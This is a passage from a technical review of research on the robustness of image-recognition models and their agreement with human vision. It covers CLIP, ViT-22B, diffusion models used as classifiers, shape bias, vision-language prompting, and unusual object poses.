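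Google's models were trained on more than standard ImageNet. *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)*, a description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says the base model was pretrained on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the standard 1,000 classes. The evidence for the large model is slightly less direct, because Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_large_patch16_224.orig_in21k* describes the same network without its final classification layer. It also lists the larger ImageNet as the pretraining data. The change log lists no other weights for a large transformer at this image size.

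The comparison is therefore confounded. ViT-L beats ResNet-50, but it also has a different architecture, is much bigger and was very probably trained on more than ten times as many images. The 2.7-point gap between the two versions of ViT-L doesn't measure the value of the 14 million images either, since both versions had probably trained on them. That gap may come from details of the fine-tuning.

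The correction also affects the regressions. If ViT-B and ViT-L belong in the large-data group, ViT-S is the only transformer left in the small one. Its weights appeared in the library before the conversion. It scored 0.579, two points above ResNet-50 and four below the best ordinary CNN. The five large-data transformers would average 0.695, against 0.697 for the nine large-data CNNs, and their average error consistency would be 0.228, against 0.224. So the 2021 study gives little reason to think that transformers as such are better than CNNs at recognising OOD images.

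### More images for the same kind of network

The effect of data is easier to see when the architecture stays almost the same. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.559. A BiT-M version of the same width, trained on 14 million images, scored 0.654, and the SWSL version, trained on 940 million, scored 0.677. ResNet-101 scored 0.583 when trained on standard ImageNet and 0.672 when trained on 14 million images.

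The first increase in data, roughly tenfold, thus came with a gain of nine or ten points, and a further increase of almost seventyfold came with only two more. Training also differed between the networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that web-scale data did not produce most of the gain for a ResNet-50. Noisy Student used a third as many images as SWSL and did far better, but it also used a much larger network and a different training method. The 2021 study had no model that would show how much each of these contributed.

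### Self-supervision and image augmentation

Self-supervised learning seemed a promising way to make machines see more like people, because people also learn to recognise objects without a label for every example. The eight self-supervised models in the 2021 study were all contrastive. A contrastive model learns to give similar internal descriptions to pictures that belong together and different ones to pictures that don't. In SimCLR, pictures belong together if they are altered copies of the same photograph.

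Five of the eight models scored between 0.468 and 0.571, no better than ordinary CNNs. The three SimCLR models scored higher, at 0.596, 0.644 and 0.677. SimCLR augments its training photographs, which means it alters them, by cropping, flipping, resizing and blurring them and distorting their colours. The SimCLR models did especially well on images with uniform noise, low contrast or high-pass filtering, although their training included none of these alterations.

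Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether the gain came from the contrastive objective or from the augmentation. They compared SimCLR models with networks of the same width that other researchers had trained on ordinary labels using SimCLR's augmentations. The supervised networks did just as well on the distorted images, so the gain came from the augmentation, and the contrastive objective added no visible benefit.

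The best SimCLR model also complicates the case for large datasets. Its score of 0.677 equals that of the SWSL ResNet-50, although SWSL had 940 million training images and SimCLR had 1.3 million. But the two networks are not the same size. This SimCLR model has four times as many channels in each layer as a standard ResNet-50, hence about sixteen times as many weights in most layers. SimCLR at the standard width scored 0.596, eight points below SWSL. Extra data thus does help a network of fixed size, but a much wider network with better augmentation can make up for the lack of it, at least in average accuracy. (Error consistency with people was 0.179 for the wide SimCLR and 0.211 for SWSL.)

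Width alone does not seem to be enough. A supervised ResNet-50 with wider inner layers scored 0.566, less than a point above the standard one, while doubling the width of SimCLR added almost five points. Perhaps a wide network's extra capacity helps only if its training images are varied, which either augmentation or a large dataset can achieve.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the objective in another way. Geirhos and colleagues compared five ResNet-50s trained with different limits on the size of the misleading alterations to their training images, from zero to 5.0. The model with a limit of zero is a control, trained on unaltered photographs.

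As the limit rose, shape bias increased but OOD accuracy eventually fell. These models developed a stronger shape bias than nearly all others in the study, yet rotating an image by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

Adversarial training raised shape bias without raising robustness to distortions, which complicates the theory that people are robust because they rely on shape. In the earlier experiment with repainted photographs, shape bias and robustness had increased together, which suggested that one caused the other. Repainting must therefore have done more than shift the network's preference from texture to shape. It may also have exposed the network to a wider range of image statistics.

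### Three explanations for CLIP

Geirhos and colleagues tested three possible reasons for CLIP's humanlike results.

The researchers first considered the amount of data. Noisy Student was trained on three quarters as many images as CLIP, yet its errors were far less humanlike. They concluded that the amount of data is presumably not what sets CLIP apart, but noted that the two models also learned from different kinds of label. Noisy Student's high accuracy also limits its kappa. The comparison suggests that a large dataset does not guarantee humanlike errors. It is weaker evidence that CLIP's errors would be as humanlike if it had been trained on less data.

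The researchers next tested whether label quality explained CLIP's advantage, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong and CLIP never learned from them. They had CLIP label all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs and trained two ResNet-50s on the results, one on CLIP's single best guess for each photograph and the other on its full set of probabilities. Neither was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50.

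This rules out the idea that CLIP's labels can pass on its robustness. It is a weaker test of whether correct labels would help, because CLIP makes mistakes too. The retrained networks agreed with the original ImageNet labels on only about 64% of the validation photographs, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so CLIP's labels were probably less accurate than the ones they replaced.

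The last explanation was CLIP's objective, matching images with text. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer, and it did poorly on nearly every distortion except high-pass filtering. The objective alone is therefore not enough. This version presumably learned from the same 400 million captioned images, since OpenAI trained CLIP with several kinds of network. If so, a web-scale dataset alone is not enough either. The researchers concluded that the architecture and the objective work together, but left open how.

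### Effective robustness

A model that is better at recognising ordinary photographs is usually better at recognising unusual ones too. Separating this general improvement from any special ability to handle unusual images helps to show what makes a model robust. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2020, called effective robustness, which OpenAI's researchers used for CLIP. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula.

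The first step is to test many models trained on standard ImageNet, both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on a shifted test set, and to fit a curve to the results. The curve gives the accuracy on the shifted set that one would expect from a model with a given accuracy on ImageNet. Effective robustness is the accuracy above this expectation:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − expected accuracy, given accuracy on ImageNet

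In an invented example, ImageNet models that score 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 68% on the shifted set, and those that score 70% typically score 58%. Model A scores 80% and 69%, which is one point above the typical shifted score, so its effective robustness is one point. Model B scores 70% and 64%, so its effective robustness is six points. Model A still recognises more of the shifted images, even though its accuracy drops by 11 points and model B's drops by only six.

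Making a model worse can raise its effective robustness. A model that guesses at random, for example, is equally inaccurate on both test sets, so its accuracy doesn't drop between them. Comparisons are therefore only meaningful between models with similar accuracy on ImageNet.

CLIP was unusually robust by this measure. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in nearly the same way as the original test set. CLIP loses about six, and people lose almost none. According to Fang and colleagues, years of work on better training algorithms had produced no such improvement. They also report that OpenAI's researchers varied CLIP's architecture and size and found no effect on its robustness.

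This can be consistent with the poor scores of the ResNet-50 version of CLIP in the human comparison, because the two findings concern different quantities and different images. Effective robustness excludes any gain that a better architecture brings by raising accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas the comparison with people includes it. OpenAI's tests also used natural shifts, such as new viewpoints, places or artistic styles, rather than artificial noise or blur. Only one of the 17 image sets in the human benchmark, the sketches, comes from a test set that researchers also use for natural shifts.

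### The same images with and without captions

Fang and colleagues tried to isolate the cause of CLIP's effective robustness. They considered the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, captions during training, text prompts during testing, and the contrastive objective.

The evidence on dataset size came from earlier experiments. When researchers trained models on random subsets of a dataset, accuracy fell on both ordinary and shifted images, but the models stayed on the same curve relating the two. A larger sample from the same source therefore makes a model more accurate without making it more robust than its accuracy predicts.

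To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed one set of images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they looked up the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had given those photographs. They found text for 463,622 of the training photographs, and 94% of these texts contained the object's name. They then trained one ResNet-50 with CLIP's method on the captions and another on the ordinary labels. Both models followed the same curve on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text model, which had learned from 400 million captions, improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

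However, those models were weak. The best one trained on natural captions recognised 31.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.7% of sketches. With accuracy that low on sketches, a real benefit from captions would be hard to detect.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem by starting from YFCC-15M, a dataset of almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP's method does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues took a SimCLR model trained on these photographs without their captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. They found these photographs with a simple word search and used the class name as an ordinary label.

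| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels from a word search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model never processed a sentence, yet it had about the same effective robustness as CLIP. Learning from sentences adds little robustness when the training images are the same. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers train on millions of varied web images that nobody has labelled by hand.

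The two remaining possible causes, the contrastive training objective and the prompts, did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Three contrastive methods applied to ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. The researchers also ran more than a hundred tests with different prompts, including class names surrounded by random words. The wording changed accuracy considerably, but effective robustness rose only where accuracy fell, as it would if random guesses were mixed in with the model's answers. CLIP's score on the human benchmark had also depended heavily on its prompts. Good prompts help CLIP use what it has learned, but they do not explain why its accuracy falls less than other models' when the images change.

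Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness, by elimination, to the distribution of its training images, meaning which kinds of picture occur and how often. They call CLIP's distribution more diverse but did not measure diversity. Their experiments compared ImageNet images with Flickr images, which differ in many ways.

### Which images help

If the kind of image matters, some sources should produce more robust models than others. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on six public sources of captioned images. They took 15 million image-caption pairs each from Flickr, the stock-photo company Shutterstock and LAION, a collection of images from all over the web. They also used 12 million each from Conceptual Captions, another web collection, and RedCaps, which comes from Reddit, and five million from a Wikipedia collection.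 No source produced the most robust model on every test.

| Shifted test set | Most robust sources |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | No clear difference |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black and white sketches) | Shutterstock |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | LAION, Conceptual Captions, Shutterstock |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | RedCaps |

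Nguyen and colleagues found that combining two sources of images gave less effective robustness than using the better source alone. They trained a model on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION. Its effective robustness fell between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly between those two levels. Even a model trained on all 30 million images was less robust for its accuracy than one trained on the better source alone. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had much the same effect as mixing their training data.

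How well a model copes with a particular shift seems to depend on the share of suitable images in its training set, rather than on the set's general diversity. A mixture of two sources is more diverse than either, yet it did not inherit the strengths of both, perhaps because each source diluted the other's suitable images. Models trained on Shutterstock may do well on sketches because it contains many drawings. If so, sketches may not really be out-of-distribution for those models, a question that researchers took up from 2023 on.

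The Wikipedia images came from a carefully edited source but were not generally better than barely filtered ones. Filtering with a trained model sometimes did help. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that used an existing CLIP model to remove web images that did not match their captions. New CLIP models trained on the remaining data were more robust on some shifts. Nguyen and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model of classification, in which mixing data also dilutes robustness. Their analysis offers a possible explanation for why filtering worked.

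The two 2022 studies clarify the 2021 regressions. In the comparison with people, every "large" dataset was also a different dataset, so its effect may come partly from new kinds of image rather than from its size. For ordinary ImageNet networks, a larger sample from the same source moves a model along the curve, while a different source can lift it above the curve. Both changes improve accuracy on unusual images and can bring a model closer to people. But Fang and Nguyen trained on at most 30 million images and did not test noise, blur or silhouettes, so applying their conclusion to most of the human benchmark is an extrapolation.

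### Later work on scale

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. It noted that other ways of learning from images and text also give strong robustness, which agrees with Fang's finding that CLIP's particular objective is not essential.

*VFA* (2024), a correlational study, compared the range of spatial frequencies that models and people use to recognise objects. People use a band about one octave wide, so its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. Models use a wider band, but larger models and models trained on larger datasets came closer to the human width. Extending the trend suggests that a model would need about 31 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to match the human width. The trend pools models with different architectures, objectives and augmentations, so it doesn't show that size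 is the cause.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, controlled such differences much better. They trained more than 600 models themselves, including ResNets, transformers and CORnet-S, and varied network size and the number of training images separately. The smallest training sets had one image per class. The largest in the main series were the full standard ImageNet and EcoSet, which has more than 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

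They measured behaviour by comparing each model's pattern of confusions on 240 images with that of primates. Unlike kappa, this comparison captures which wrong category an observer chooses. They also compared the models' internal activity with recordings from four visual areas of the brain, then averaged the behavioural score and the four neural scores into one measure of alignment.

More training data improved this average more than additional parameters did. According to the fitted curves, the best way to use ten times as much computing power is to train on about five times as many samples with only twice as many parameters. CNNs and networks with feedback loops had an advantage over transformers when data was scarce, but the differences between architectures shrank as the training sets grew. Models trained on photographs of places fell below the curve for general photographs, and training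 on handwritten digits hardly helped.

These results come from a proper experiment and support the emphasis on data, but they address a different question. The experiment used 240 images rather than the 17 OOD sets, and its training sets were far below web scale. The main comparisons used models trained to classify labelled images, so they provide little evidence about other training objectives.

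Gokce and Schrimpf also found that agreement with the brain recordings levelled off while agreement in behaviour kept improving. Their curve for behaviour approaches a perfect score as computing power grows without limit, but with their published exponent of 0.06, halving the remaining difference from primates would take roughly a hundred thousand times as much.

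## 2023 onward: larger models and image generators used as classifiers

None of the models in the 2021 comparison matched people's preference for shape, and even CLIP's errors resembled a person's far less than another person's did. Two lines of work in 2023 improved on both measures. Google trained a far larger vision transformer, and researchers at Google DeepMind turned image generators into classifiers.

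### A transformer with 22 billion parameters

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, which has more than five times as many parameters as the largest earlier vision transformer of its type. It trained for about three passes over about four billion images from an extended version of JFT, a Google collection. Like ordinary ImageNet networks, it learned from labels rather than captions. The labels were assigned semi-automatically from a list of 30,000.

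For the comparison with people, the researchers fine-tuned three versions on ImageNet, each with a different image size. Their paper plots the results on the 17 sets, and Jaini and colleagues give the numbers.

| Image size in fine-tuning | OOD accuracy | Accuracy difference | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 0.837 | 0.030 | 0.197 |
| 384 pixels | 0.798 | 0.018 | 0.258 |
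| 560 pixels | 0.639 | 0.022 | 0.281 |

Dehghani and colleagues report that ViT-22B leads on every measure of the benchmark, though its three versions lead on different measures. The 224-pixel version is the most accurate, just ahead of Noisy Student and at least ten points ahead of people. The 384-pixel version comes closest to human accuracy in individual conditions and has a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people. The 560-pixel version has the most humanlike errors of the three, level with CLIP's, but its accuracy is seven to nine points below people's.

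The same pretrained network can therefore do much better or much worse than people, depending on the fine-tuning. The paper doesn't explain why. The benchmark's images measure 224 by 224 pixels, so the other two versions presumably received enlarged copies, which look softer than real photographs of the larger size.

Part of the rise in error consistency comes from the fall in accuracy, because a model that is much more accurate than people can't have a high kappa with them. If people's accuracy averages about 72%, the highest possible kappa for the three versions is roughly 0.67, 0.79 and 0.82, based on average accuracy alone. The measured values are about 30%, 33% and 34% of these limits, so the versions differ less in how humanlike their errors are than in their raw scores.

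These results can't separate the effect of the model's size from the effect of its four billion training images, because the other models in the comparison came from the 2021 benchmark and differed in both. Dehghani and colleagues ran a cleaner test on ObjectNet, the set of photographs with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. They compared ViT-22B with ViT-e, a 3.9-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same images, leaving both networks unchanged and training only a final layer on ImageNet. ViT-22B was 0.3 points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 2.8 points more accurate on ObjectNet (74.3% against 71.5%). A larger model seems to help with unusual photographs even when accuracy on ordinary ones has almost stopped improving. Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet raised accuracy on both sets, but more on ImageNet, so effective robustness fell.

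ViT-22B was less humanlike on another measure, which compares a model's internal features with people's judgments of which images look alike. A version adapted to 64-by-64-pixel images scored 64.9, much lower than the other models in the comparison and only a little above the 62.3 scored by an untrained copy.

### How an image generator classifies a picture

ViT-22B and the 52 models of 2021 are discriminative, meaning they learned to tell images or classes apart. A text-to-image model learns to produce a picture that fits a description. Researchers use one as a generative classifier by working out which class description best accounts for a given picture.

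The method uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a class given an image is proportional to the probability of the image given the class, multiplied by how common the class is. The benchmark's sixteen categories are equally common, so the best answer is the class whose description makes the image most probable.

Two of the three generators that Jaini and colleagues tested, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and cannot easily compute the probability of a picture, but its reconstruction errors provide an estimate. The procedure has four steps:

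1. Choose a random noise level t between 0 and 1, and add that much noise to the test image.
2. Give the noisy image to the model once for each class, with a text such as "A bad photo of a dog", and let the model reconstruct the clean image.
3. Measure the squared difference between each reconstruction and the original image, and multiply it by a weight that depends on t.
4. Repeat this with new noise, average the weighted errors for each class, and choose the class with the smallest average.

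In symbols, x is the test image, x_t its noisy copy and x̃ the reconstruction:

error(class) = average over noise and t of [ w(t) × ‖x − x̃(x_t, class, t)‖² ]

w(t) = exp(−7t)

The weight is about 0.50 at t = 0.1 and 0.03 at t = 0.5, so lightly noised copies count far more than heavily noised ones. Jaini and colleagues took this weighting from earlier work and call it a heuristic.

Imagen works directly on pixels. The researchers used only its first stage, for which they shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of a 512-by-512 image. The third generator, Parti, turns a 256-by-256 image into a sequence of codes and predicts them one after another. It can compute an image's probability exactly, with one pass per class and no added noise.

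The method doesn't work with every generator. Muse, another text-to-image model, scored at about chance even on clean photographs. When it couldn't produce a realistic picture of a class, it often returned something close to the original image, so the wrong class had the smallest error. The method is also slow, because a diffusion model has to make many reconstructions for each class, and Jaini and colleagues don't consider it a practical classifier.

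### Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti against people

| Observer | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | about 0.71 to 0.73 | probably 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B (384 pixels) | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti all have a shape bias within the range found among individual people, which no earlier model had achieved. Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which were not trained to classify, also come close to human accuracy, but Parti does not.

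CLIP is the best comparison for Imagen's errors because, with 80 phrasings per class, it has almost the same accuracy (0.708 against 0.706) and the same accuracy difference. Imagen's error consistency is 0.309 and CLIP's is 0.281. Klein and colleagues' resampling cast doubt on differences of about this size between models, so Imagen's lead may not be real. However, Imagen needed only one phrasing per class, while CLIP's accuracy falls to 0.55 with one.

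On cue-conflict images, the generators' errors resemble people's more than they resemble those of discriminative models. This partly follows from the generators' high shape bias, because only the shape counts as the right answer on these images, so any model that nearly always follows the shape will be right on many of the images that people get right. The average over all 17 sets depends less on shape bias, and on that average Imagen's agreement with people is still well below the agreement between two people.

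Imagen also matches people on blurred photographs, one of the five image sets on which people still outperformed models in 2021. However, all three generators do much worse than people on rotated images. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the generators also have trouble producing rotated pictures when prompted for "an upside-down image of a dog", so the same limitation may affect both recognition and generation.

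On high-pass images, which contain only fine detail, Imagen does much worse than people, while Stable Diffusion and Parti do better than Imagen. The researchers suggest that the weighting causes Imagen's poor decisions on these images because it emphasises low noise levels. The same weighting affects Stable Diffusion differently because that model compares compressed descriptions instead of pixels. Another possible reason for Imagen's poor results is that shrinking a picture to 64 by 64 pixels removes much of the fine detail.

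Jaini and colleagues describe all three generators as roughly matching people on most distortions other than rotation and high-pass filtering. This seems to overstate Parti's performance. Its average over the 17 sets is at least 12 points below people's, a total shortfall of at least 204 points. Scoring zero on both the rotation and high-pass sets would account for at most 200, so Parti must have fallen behind on other sets too.

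### Noise, shape bias and generative training

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the generators' preference for shape comes from being trained to remove noise. Noise hides fine detail first, and texture is mostly fine detail, so a model trained this way may rely more on coarser structure such as an object's outline. Across the models they compared, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation of 0.59).

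To test this idea, they trained a ResNet-50 on standard ImageNet with the kind of noise that diffusion models use. The network learned only to predict labels. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the researchers also added noise to the test images. Noise can evidently produce much of the effect without generative training, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Parti reaches 92% shape bias without any diffusion noise.

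The generators were also trained on different data from ordinary classifiers, so their results don't show whether learning to generate images makes a model more robust. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) raise this objection in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* and note that robustness to distortions might come from diffusion in particular. They therefore trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on the same data.

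The study used four image tests and one text test. In several of them, a misleading cue usually goes with the label. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, but very few of the blond people in the training photographs are men, so a classifier can learn to use gender as a shortcut. The researchers measured accuracy on the group in which such a shortcut causes the most errors, or on data from a new source, such as tissue images from another hospital.

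The generative classifiers did best on all five tests, but their lead varied widely. On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, they scored 79.4% on the worst group, against 32.9% for the best discriminative method. On CelebA, they led by only half a point (69.4% against 68.9%).

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to what each kind of model has to learn. A discriminative model can use the shortcut to classify most training images correctly, and then learns little more from those images. A generative model has to account for the whole image, including the object. In the text test, the training signal from the easy examples did fade quickly in the discriminative model but not in the generative one. In a simplified mathematical model, they also found conditions under which discriminative classifiers do better, particularly when the true cue is unreliable.

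This is better evidence for generative training than the comparison on the 17 sets, because the models were trained on the same data. The image generators were still much larger, with 395 million parameters against 26 million in a ResNet-50. Using a larger ResNet-152 did not improve the discriminative results, but that network is still far smaller than the generators. The study also doesn't compare models with people or test blur, silhouettes or sketches, so it can't show that generative training brings models closer to human recognition.

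### High shape bias without high accuracy

In the scores that Jaini and colleagues report, models with a higher shape bias are not consistently more accurate on OOD images, as they should be if reliance on shape made recognition robust.

| Model | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, 14 million images | 42% | 0.73 |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings | 57% | 0.71 |
| CLIP, one phrasing | 80% | 0.55 |
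| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 21% | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 |

CLIP provides the clearest example, since switching from 80 phrasings to one raises its shape bias by 23 points and lowers its accuracy by 16. (The paper's text describes this CLIP as the large version, while its tables label it as the smaller base version.)

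Adding noise only in training nearly triples ResNet-50's shape bias but raises its accuracy by only about a point. With noise in testing as well, its shape bias comes fairly close to that of people, but it is no more accurate than AlexNet. ViT-L, by contrast, matches human accuracy with a shape bias of 42%. A high shape bias is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robust recognition, at least as the benchmark measures them.

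*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that shape bias may not explain robustness. A 2021 study found that training on repainted photographs may improve robustness independently of shape bias. In a 2024 study, neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted how well ImageNet models generalise.

### Prompts and vision-language models

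CLIP's shape bias changes with the wording of the class names, so a chat assistant that accepts pictures might follow a direct instruction to look at shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a wide range of vision-language models (VLMs). In most of these models, an image encoder, often CLIP's, processes the picture, and a language model uses the encoder's output to write the answer.

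The researchers showed the models cue-conflict images and asked them either to choose one of the sixteen categories or to write a short description. With neutral instructions, the average shape bias was 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for descriptions. Both are slightly above the roughly 60% of a large CLIP model and far below the 96% of people. OpenAI's GPT-4V was an outlier, partly because it refused to answer about a tenth of the multiple-choice questions.

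Instructions had a limited effect. Asking for the texture changed the answers more than asking for the shape, which often made little difference compared with a neutral question. Shape bias varied most in InternVL-Chat 1.1, from 49% to 72%, with little change in how often the model named one of the two objects. The researchers had another language model search for the most effective prompts using the test images, so those prompts might work less well on new images.

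People can't fully switch their preference either. In a control experiment for the 2019 texture study, participants told to ignore the shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%. This is about the same as InternVL's shape bias with the prompt that favoured shape most.

Gavrikov and colleagues also measured the confidence that three of the models assigned to each possible answer. Nearly all of it went to the answer matching one cue, and in one model the second most likely answer usually did not match the other cue. The encoders' output evidently still contained information about both cues, since the full models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below their encoders' to 7.4 points above it. The researchers conclude that the language model largely discards one of the cues. They did not test whether steering a model towards shape makes it better at recognising blurred pictures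 or silhouettes, and the results for CLIP and ResNet-50 give little reason to assume that it does.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

All these shape-bias scores depend on one set of 1,280 artificial images. Burgert and colleagues argue that its design pushes networks towards texture and people towards shape, for three reasons. The "texture" also carries colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture class fills more of the picture. The participants answered by clicking on icons that resemble silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

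They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network might follow texture when it conflicts with shape because the texture is more prominent, even if the network depends mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and recorded how accurate the network remained. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removes colour.

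Twenty people took the test. They saw each image for the usual 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, but chose from written class names instead of icons. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
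| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when texture is reduced but only 28% when local shapes are broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training more than doubles the 28% without changing the architecture, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that training matters more than convolution. CLIP comes closest to people in every column.

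The comparison between columns is uncertain because the manipulations are not equally strong. In the study's measurements on ImageNet photographs, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape information. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removed more information. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes a feature completely, and that shuffling adds artificial edges. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they may be unusually easy for that network.

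Comparing observers within a column avoids the problem of unequal strength. When texture is reduced, people lose about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 loses 20%. So an ordinary CNN does depend on texture more than people do, even if local shape matters more to it than the 2019 study suggested. The large difference in shape bias between people and ResNet-50 probably reflects a real difference in how they recognise objects, but the exact percentages depend on the test.

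### Scores for newer models

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues covers 31 models, but only 14 of the 17 image sets. The models include CNNs, vision transformers, several versions of CLIP and another vision-language model, BLIP, but no text-to-image generators or current chat assistants. A brief search in October 2026 found no scores on all 17 sets for image models released in 2025 or 2026. The highest average accuracy it found is still ViT-22B's 0.837, and the highest error consistency is Imagen's 0.309, both from 2023.

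## 2022 to 2026: poses, broken outlines and hidden shapes

Most of the image sets on which models overtook people in 2021 change a picture's local appearance. Noise alters individual pixels and stylization repaints surfaces, but both leave the object's outline and the arrangement of its parts roughly intact. Other changes affect the object's global structure. Tipping a chair over and viewing it from below hides some parts, reveals others and makes the rest look shorter. Breaking a drawn outline into short dashes leaves only their alignment as a clue. The houses and trees of a village scene can together form the shape of a cat, although no single house looks like part of one.

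Recognising such objects requires relating distant parts of the picture to each other. People outperformed models on sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings in 2021, which suggested that this would be difficult for models. Researchers have tested it more directly since 2022.

### Turned pictures and turned objects

The best models beat people on rotated photographs in 2021, but that test rotated the whole picture, so the same side of the object stayed in view. A program can rotate any training photograph this way, and the training of Noisy Student, the most accurate model in 2021, included rotated pictures. Turning the object itself in depth, however, reveals surfaces that the original photograph doesn't show. No simple operation on a flat picture can supply them, so engineers can't easily add such views to a large training set.

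Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on 27,540 pictures of objects in unusual orientations. They rendered the pictures from 3D models of 17 objects, such as a fire engine and a rocking chair, that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. In unusual poses, the networks lost 29.5 percentage points of accuracy on average, ranging from 14.5 for Noisy Student to 45.5 for the worst network.

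The researchers also compared three kinds of rotation: turning the whole picture, turning the object within the picture plane while the background stayed upright, and turning the object in depth. Noisy Student was very robust to the first kind but not to the other two, so even a flat rotation can cause errors if the background doesn't turn with the object. Weaker networks, by contrast, did better with an upright background, presumably because they relied on it to identify the object.

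Networks did worse when changes were combined. When Abbas and Deny rotated the objects around all three axes and resized them, Noisy Student's accuracy fell to 75%, and other networks lost up to 78 points. For most networks, accuracy on the combined changes was close to the product of the accuracies for each change alone. For example, a network that recognised 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones (invented numbers) would recognise about 56% of objects that were both rotated and resized.

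Very large training sets helped, but not reliably. SWAG, a family of networks trained on up to 3.6 billion Instagram images, did worse than Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million. A smaller network trained with the same method on the same 300 million images did only about as well as many networks trained on 14 million. CLIP also did worse than expected for a network trained on 400 million images, and Abbas and Deny point out that it was not fine-tuned on ImageNet's categories.

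Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, compared changes in pose with other everyday changes. They rendered about 7 million images of objects from 54 categories and trained eleven pretrained models on objects in a standard setting. They then tested the models on new objects, varying one factor at a time. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

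| What changed | Only the final layer trained | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42 | 50 |
| Background | 26 | 22 |
| Size | 23 | 20 |
| Position | 6 | 6 |
| Colour of the light | 2 | 3 |

Pose was by far the most harmful change, and architecture made little difference. Ibrahim and colleagues report that models pretrained on the 14-million-image ImageNet were substantially more robust than those pretrained on the standard one, but for pose the advantage was small, averaging about three points across the four kinds of model they tested with both datasets. The fine-tuned CLIP lost 51 points, no better than the average, so a lack of fine-tuning is less likely to explain its result in the other study.

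Training the models on varied poses helped, but mainly for the categories they had seen in those poses. They still did poorly on varied poses of other categories, unless those categories were very similar to the ones seen in varied poses.

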